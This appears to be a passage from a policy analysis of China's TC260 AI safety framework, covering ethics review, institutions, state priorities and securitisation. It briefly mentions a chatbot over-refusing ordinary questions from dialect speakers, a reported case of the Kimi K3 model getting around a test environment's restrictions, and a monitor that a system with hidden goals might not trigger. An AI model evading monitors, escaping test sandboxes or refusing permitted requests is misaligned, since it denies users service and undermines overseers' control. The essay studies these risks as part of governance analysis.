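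Their remedy likewise extends ethics review to advanced AI. Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and Yang and colleagues propose an "ethicist AI" to mediate between people and machines. Under their plan, a system that met a moral conflict it couldn't resolve would suspend its action and report to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. A monitor would trigger the suspension when the model's predictions became unusually poor, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of moral confusion. This is the plan's weak point, because a system with clear but hidden goals might never set off the monitor.

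None of this reasoning depends on TC260's framework, which Yang and colleagues never mention. They say the new ethics review measures made the work urgent. Their appendix lists more than forty AI laws, strategies and sets of principles from around the world. It includes NIST's risk framework twice but omits TC260's.

Ethics and safety are connected as concepts in China, but the framework mostly recorded that connection rather than creating it. This conclusion rests on only two works, and officials who draft standards may use the framework far more than academics do. TC260 also made the connection more precise by stating in version 3.0 that biased training data can interfere with aligning a model's values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the two fields meet most directly in value alignment. About 31 per cent of their bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of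 disengaged ones, while none of the bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack. TC260 has therefore identified one of the more promising subjects for joint work, although listing it doesn't ensure that anyone will do that work.

### Institutions: one committee, separate procedures

TC260 brings ethics and safety together in one institution by publishing both the framework and the ethics guidelines of May 2026. But it was already working on both subjects in 2021, and the people who carry out its advice still follow separate procedures.

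Ethics review is the clearest example. The measures issued in March 2026, eighteen months after version 1.0 of the framework, kept ethics committees separate. If the framework had merged ethics and safety, officials might have made ethics review part of the security assessments that companies already carry out for the CAC. Instead, a company with a new medical chatbot may have to satisfy an ethics committee about the project and the CAC about the chatbot's answers. Neither procedure includes tests for loss of control, so AI laboratories and research institutes do most of that testing.

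This resembles what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence, in which one group handles fairness and another handles alignment. They warn that both groups can then miss problems that involve fairness and alignment together. Suppose the company's safety engineers train the chatbot to refuse dangerous medical questions, and it starts refusing ordinary questions from people who write in a regional dialect. The ethics committee approved the project before the engineers added the safeguard, and the engineers tested only whether the chatbot refused dangerous questions. Patients who use the dialect get worse service even though both groups did their jobs.

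Separate institutions also have an advantage, because an ethics committee can object to a product that passes every security test, which would be harder if the same office ran both checks. The framework could still be useful as a common reference, for example if it led the committee to ask the engineers about refusals. But there is no sign yet that it has led to merged budgets, staff or inspections, so there is little support for the claim that a single list prevents a split between institutions.

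### People: different circles, with some links

In the same month as the Fudan report, the Singapore AI Safety Institute released another document on advanced AI, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than a hundred people from thirteen countries contributed to it. The steering committee includes Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Other contributors work at Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group, which have also helped draft TC260's documents.

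None of the Fudan report's authors or advisers is among the named contributors to the Singapore document, though the two groups were writing about many of the same dangers at the same time. Even Pan Xudong, a contributor who works at Fudan, did not work on Yang's report. This lack of overlap is what we would expect if Chinese ethicists and safety researchers moved in different professional circles. But it is weak evidence of a wider division, because a philosophy institute and an international meeting of AI scientists would naturally draw on different people.

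The Singapore document also doesn't follow TC260's range of subjects. The policy areas it draws from its research priorities include child sexual abuse imagery and users' mental health as well as weapons and loss of control, so its contributors aren't concerned only with distant catastrophes. But none of the seven areas from cyber misuse to loss of control is about discrimination. Chinese specialists helped write this narrower agenda with foreign colleagues even though their country's main AI risk list includes bias. Rumman Chowdhury, an American known for work on algorithmic bias, also contributed, so the narrower agenda can't be due simply to a lack of contributors from the ethics side.

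China's ethics and safety circles are linked. One of the Fudan report's advisers is Fan Kefeng, the deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute who discussed the rules on companion chatbots. Fan is also secretary-general of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance. Another adviser, Zhang Ping, directs a centre for AI safety and governance at Peking University. Yang and colleagues discuss work by Bengio and Zhou, so these ethicists read safety research even if they don't co-author it with safety researchers.

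Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, has proposed managing the risks of advanced models by identifying each risk, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating the risk, and then reducing and governing it. Yang and colleagues accept this procedure for ordinary AI but argue that it fails for superintelligence, because nobody can calculate the probabilities and because the system may change the people who are supposed to judge it. TC260's framework also identifies and grades risks, so the objection applies to it. Yicai's 2026 editorial also disputed safety specialists' priorities.

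These writers disagreed about method and priorities after TC260 had published its joint list. China seems to lack two organised camps that question each other's motives, but there are likelier explanations for that than a list. Roytburg and Miller trace much of the Western safety field to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority and has funded research on it. Critics on the ethics side built their own institutes and conferences. China has far fewer independent funders and campaign groups, and the authorities limit public campaigning, so a disagreement among experts is less likely to become a public fight. Some disagreements may take place in committee meetings that leave no public record.

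The claim that a single list of risks keeps ethics and safety researchers working together is unproven, but researchers could test it. Chinese scientists publish heavily at several of the conferences that Roytburg and Miller studied. Repeating that analysis year by year for authors at Chinese institutions would show how often ethics and safety researchers worked together before and after the framework's release in September 2024. If the framework made a difference, joint work should have grown faster in China than elsewhere after the release.

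## Whether the framework subordinates ethics and safety to state priorities

Chinese specialists who study discrimination by AI and those who study loss of control may share little besides the framework's list of risks, but they answer to the same state. TC260 writes the list under the guidance of the CAC, which is also a party office. A critic could object that ethics and safety have both become part of state security, even while accepting that China has no open dispute between the two.

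The charge is hard to test because protecting citizens and protecting the state often require the same measures, such as keeping instructions for nerve agents out of chatbots. "Subordination" is therefore most useful as a term for choices TC260 could have made differently. If state interests determine which harms are on the list, how TC260 defines them or which come first, the list should include harms that matter mainly to the state and omit harms that the state causes. TC260 might also call the same act a risk when a foreigner does it and good practice when China does, and it would put the state's interests before citizens' when the two conflict.

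### Harms that matter mainly to the state

Seven of the 26 risk entries in version 1.0 mention national security, sovereignty, social order or stability, government secrets or foreign trade restrictions. Several of these risks, such as chemical weapons and failures in power supply or medicine, would hurt ordinary people at least as much as the government. Ideological security, cognitive warfare, disruption of the social order and foreign export controls are more clearly state concerns.

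"Ideological security" appears once in version 1.0, in the item on harmful content. TC260 did not define the term, which Chinese officials generally use to mean protecting the party's doctrine from rival ideas. In version 3.0, the items on models and training data warn of "illegal information" (违法信息). Chinese law forbids incitement against the socialist system, so this phrase covers political content even though it doesn't mention ideology.

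The 2024 framework had a separate item on cognitive warfare, which covered fake news, extremist propaganda and social media bots that set the public agenda. A year later, in a commentary on version 2.0 reported by Jiang, Wang Yingchun counted "cognitive confrontation" among the familiar safety topics. Part of the 2024 item repeats, almost word for word, the Global AI Governance Initiative's passage against foreign interference. Chinese diplomats wrote that passage as a demand on foreign governments, and TC260 turned it into a risk for developers to manage. Taken literally, the wording also condemns Chinese influence campaigns abroad.

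TC260 listed disruption of the social order under ethics in version 1.0 and as a derivative risk in version 2.0. Of the framework's concerns, this is the one for which it is hardest to identify who is harmed. A couple who decide against having children after long talks with a chatbot have not necessarily suffered any harm, though a government trying to raise the birth rate may object to their decision. Sudden changes in work and schooling do hurt people, which is a more charitable reason for including the item. But version 2.0 lists falling demand for labour and weaker independent learning separately, so the social order item mostly adds concern for the order itself.

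The item on export controls has barely changed since 2024. TC260 still accuses "certain countries" (个别国家) of maliciously cutting the global supply chain, and in version 3.0 it added services to the chips, software and tools that China might lose. The addition would cover a foreign company's refusal to let Chinese customers use its models.

Every government's list of risks reflects its position in the world, which is a fair reply to critics of these four concerns. NIST, the US standards institute, has little reason to list losing access to American chips as a risk, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers US controls on chip exports. The presence of state concerns on TC260's list is therefore weak evidence that the framework subordinates ethics and safety to them, especially as they are a minority of the entries.

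### Harms that the state causes

The framework's omissions are more revealing. The official English text of version 1.0 does not contain the words "police" or "surveillance". It describes government departments as regulators, as users whose staff might leak secrets, and as operators that need emergency controls.

TC260 did describe a harm that a government could cause. Item 3.2.4(a), on sorting people into groups, mentions analysing their behaviour, social and economic status and personalities, which describes police profiling well. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reported that a police data platform in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim population, flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour such as using a lot of electricity. TC260 did not say who might do the sorting, so a reader can take the item to be about shops, banks and employers.

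The framework's 2024 advice for government users protects the public from AI systems that go wrong and the users from leaks and hackers, but it does little about harm from a system that works as its owner intends. Suppose a city's police buy a face recognition system and use it to stop members of one ethnic group more often than others. Under the advice, they should assess the system's long-term effects "to avoid technology abuse", use strong passwords, encrypt sensitive data, keep the system under human authorisation and record the cases in which officers reject its decisions. The police could do nearly all of this and still stop people in the same way, since officers approve every stop.

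Someone who wanted to object would still find some support in the text. The countermeasure against discrimination covers ethnicity and belief, and TC260 made no exception for public bodies. TC260 also called for a mechanism to handle public complaints about AI risks, but it gave nobody the job of overseeing the police.

TC260 is a cybersecurity standards committee, but its framework also covers birth rates, creativity and the use of land and water, so it can't easily dismiss policing as outside its field. An official text can also treat the state as a source of harm, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act bans some predictions of crime based only on profiling and restricts live face recognition by police in public places. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments protected their own interests too. If all states do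 the same, that explains why TC260 listed the state's worries, but not why it left out police misuse.

The same pattern appears in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025), by a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng takes bias seriously and calls racial bias in face recognition a "grey rhino", a danger that people can see coming and still ignore. He blames the neglect on commercial interests and habits of thought. He treats companies as the source of the danger and gives public authorities the job of preventing it. He mentions the risk of biased AI in criminal justice only in his summary of foreign research, and writes that Chinese scholars have approached the ethics of AI more through philosophy.

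### How TC260 defines harm

Export controls are the simplest example of a risk whose definition depends on who acts. Version 1.0 lists foreign export restrictions as a risk, while one of its technical measures requires Chinese companies to comply with export control requirements when they provide models abroad. Both positions are normal for a government, but together they mean that TC260 objects to restrictions on China, not to export restrictions in general.

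The definition of privacy harm matters more to ordinary people. In 2024 TC260 listed collecting data "without consent" as a risk. The corresponding item in version 3.0, 2.1.3(e), lists collecting and using personal information "in violation of the rules" (违规). The state makes those rules, and China's personal information law lets public bodies handle people's data to carry out their legal duties. Authorised surveillance would therefore not count as a risk under the newer wording, even if people disliked it.

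Yet the next item in version 3.0 gives individuals some new protection. TC260 lists the risk that a model will damage a person's rights by giving inaccurate or incomplete information about them. It is hard to see what the state gains from this item, which suggests that TC260 did not write the list only to serve the authorities.

Version 3.0 also changes the item on algorithmic bias. It drops the grounds of discrimination named in version 1.0, which included ethnicity and religion. Critics might suspect that TC260 wanted to avoid those two, the most sensitive grounds in China. But the new wording also covers unfairness in an algorithm's purpose and decisions, as well as its output. A program designed to single out a minority would be unfair in its purpose even if it made no technical mistakes. Companies lose little guidance, because other Chinese rules still name eight grounds of discrimination.

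"Control" is the term most open to political use. Weng's review of research on technology getting out of control begins with Nick Bostrom's warning that AI might improve itself faster than people can manage. He groups this with an argument by the Chinese legal scholar Liu Yanhong that foreign systems such as ChatGPT could bring ideological infiltration and weaken China's digital sovereignty. Liu objects to foreign control of these systems, which is a different problem from the loss of human control that Bostrom describes.

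TC260 kept safety separate from state priorities in version 3.0's item on deceptive models, which an American laboratory could have written in nearly the same terms. State interests have shaped the framework's definition of privacy harm much more than its definition of a model that resists control.

### The order of interests in principle 1.1

Each version's first principle includes a promise of prompt action against risks to certain interests. The order of those interests has changed since 2024:

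| Place in the sentence | Version 1.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | National security | The public's lawful rights and interests (公众合法权益) |
| Second | The public interest | The public interest (社会公共利益) |
| Third | Individuals' lawful rights and interests | National security (国家安全) |
| Fourth | None | Human survival and development (人类生存发展) |

The Chinese text of version 1.0 lists the interests in the same order as the English, but has "the public" (公众) instead of "individuals". TC260 therefore reversed the order of the three original interests and added human survival at the end.

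The list in version 3.0 runs from the smallest group to the largest: members of the public, society, the nation and humanity. Putting the public first therefore doesn't show that it now outranks the state. If the first place is the most important, human survival is the least important, which TC260 can hardly have meant. If importance grows with size, national security still outranks the public's rights, and human survival outranks both. TC260 most likely wanted to add humanity and arranged the rest of the list to lead up to it.

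TC260 wasn't consistent about the order of concerns in 2024 either. It listed the safety of citizens' lives and property before national and ideological security in its item on harmful content, but national security before public health in its item on weapons. This inconsistency suggests that TC260 didn't attach great importance to the order.

The principles in version 1.0 included a clause on national sovereignty, followed by one on protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. TC260 left both out of version 3.0, whose principles go straight from the healthy development of AI to making sure that the technology benefits humanity. Version 3.0 would look more liberal than it is if only the loss of the sovereignty clause were quoted, and less liberal if only the loss of the rights clause were.

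Neither version of TC260's framework includes a rule for resolving conflicts between state priorities and ethics or safety. The binding rules are better evidence of actual priorities, and they have focused more on political content than on discrimination.

### Comprehensive national security

Critics who think the framework subordinates ethics and safety to state priorities can point to a doctrine that ranks interests. Xi Jinping's "comprehensive national security concept" (总体国家安全观), set out in 2014, extends national security beyond armies and borders to the economy, culture, society, technology and other fields, and officials have since added AI. China's National Security Law of 2015 makes the people's security the purpose (宗旨) of national security work and political security its root (根本). Political security means, above all, the continued rule of the Communist Party. If AI risks belong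 to national security, this ranking would put bias and loss of control below the party's hold on power.

The framework gives this argument less direct support than its English text suggests. TC260 opens the principles of versions 1.0 and 3.0 with a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". "Comprehensive" here translates 综合, while Xi's domestic doctrine uses 总体. TC260's phrase comes from Chinese foreign policy and mainly concerns relations between countries. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), from a school of Marxism in Chengdu, apply it to AI in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*. They treat common security as the goal of governing AI safety, comprehensive security as its main task, cooperation as the method and sustainability as the driving force. They write approvingly of China's plan for governing AI safety globally.

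The domestic doctrine is much easier to recognise in what the security services write. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in a government magazine. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen named six main risks, one of them to the security of the political regime. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his warning that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security. The translator David Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, explains why the ministry is concerned. AI can cheaply mass-produce persuasive, varied text that seems human, and this could threaten the party's leadership and the socialist system.

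Chen also called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The framework already describes such a system, but TC260 cannot compel anyone to follow it, whereas the Ministry of State Security runs an intelligence service. If the ministry gained a larger role in AI policy, its ranking of risks could matter more than the order of words in principle 1.1.

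Puel (2026) makes the critical case in general terms in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, arguing that China's race for AI is inseparable from the party's need to preserve its control. This argument fits Chen's essay well but the framework less closely, since much of the list concerns faulty robots, badly labelled data and similar problems that no ruling party has a special interest in. Political security could still act as a veto that officials seldom need to use, because a committee can write freely about problems that nobody expects to threaten the party.

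### What changes when a risk becomes a security matter

Critics can also make this criticism using the theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a nation. If the audience accepts the claim, the authorities can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real and focuses on who may decide, and under what limits, once people treat an issue as a security matter.

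The political scientist Jinghan Zeng applied the theory to China in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), arguing that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This argument complicates the usual criticism, because mobilising people behind AI can speed up its development, and security concerns can justify building stronger models as well as restricting them.

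Chinese scholars also use "securitisation" (安全化) critically, though often about the world outside China. Cai Cuihong and Zhang Luyao (2023), in *系统性困境与方向选择*, describe it as one of three trends that have slowed the global governance of cyberspace, along with fragmentation and the formation of rival camps. They want China to help overcome these trends by acting as a bridge between countries. Their article is about cyberspace in general, but the same worry could apply to a framework that treats every AI risk as a kind of 安全.

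Weng's article clearly states what the theory predicts. He writes that while a risk is still developing and its outcome is uncertain, ordinary standards should not strictly bind public authorities, who may act, within the law, as soon as the risk shows signs of causing harm. However, he expects the authorities to shift, as the danger fades, from measures that remove it quickly to measures that protect rights and limit the side effects of the earlier ones, so people whose rights suffered in the meantime would have to wait for that shift.

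His proposals show how much intervention such reasoning can support. He would treat the worst case as certain rather than improbable. Critical systems would need a physical cut-off that their software cannot override, and models that can write their own code would need monthly audits. Developers would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme failures. Companies launching a new AI system would also have to pay to repair the discrimination and privacy harms, or "ethical debt", of their previous one. Ethics remains in this scheme as one of the things the security system protects, and the authorities decide when a company has repaired enough of the harm.

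TC260 has not gone nearly as far. It recommends tests, logs, registration and stop buttons, most of which are routine management. The political scientist Olaf Corry uses the word "riskification" for a milder process, in which officials treat a problem as a lasting source of possible harm and manage it with long-term precautions instead of emergency powers. That describes the framework better than securitisation does. Securitisation theory also assumes that an issue is openly debated until it is treated as a security matter. Chinese AI policy had little open debate to begin with, so the 安全 label is more likely to shift influence between offices, for example from the science ministry's ethics committees to the CAC.

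Defenders of the label can reply that it brought catastrophic risk to the attention of people with power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the subject from version 1.0 through the new principle in version 2.0 to Xi's speech in July 2026. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The warning was one sentence long in 2024, and within two years it had reached Xi and a set of regulatory guidelines.

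The sequence doesn't prove that the label caused the attention, because AI became much more capable over the same period and governments without any such list also grew more worried. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, the hacking ability of the best models changed how Beijing saw the danger. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a computer worm that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments. Chen also warned about what advanced American models could do to China's critical infrastructure. The label probably helped in a more limited way, by giving officials who were already worried about cyberattacks a document that also listed loss of control.

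### Whether ethics or safety loses more

The party has its own reason to fear loss of control, which it lacks for discrimination. Sheehan and Singer write that Beijing worries about AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". A system that nobody can stop is a danger to party leaders and ordinary citizens alike, so on this risk a state can serve its own interests and still do what safety researchers ask. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, extends the point to foreign relations, arguing that both China and the United States have reasons to want stronger governance.

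The overlap works in only one direction. AI that escapes all human control also escapes the party's, but AI that the party controls may be beyond anyone else's control. If the police could reliably shut down an AI system, that would reassure a researcher worried about rogue AI, but it would not help people under police surveillance.

Ethics is therefore subordinated more than safety, though not in every case. The state can side with people harmed by companies at little political risk, and it has done so for delivery workers, women facing discrimination and children attached to chatbots. But the framework has no entry that names the authorities as a cause of harm. Much of the AI ethics research outside China concerns harms of this kind, including those from policing, welfare decisions and public surveillance. A Chinese ethicist can use the framework to criticise a recruitment platform much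 more easily than a public security bureau.

Elsewhere, safety gives way to state priorities, chiefly where it would slow China's development of AI. Innovation is still the "first task" in version 3.0, and as Rao's headline indicates, Beijing rejected American calls for slower development in the same week that Chen listed the dangers. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, describes China dismissing such talk as "fearmongering" and argues that Beijing is more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart. A state with these concerns will readily fund better defences against hackers and disinformation, but it will be slower to tell a national champion to stop training its best model.

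Safety also depends on someone being free to publish bad news about such a company. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times cites the case as a sign that Chinese models can evade controls too. TC260 recommends outside evaluation but does not say whether a Chinese evaluator could publish such a result if the authorities preferred to keep it quiet.
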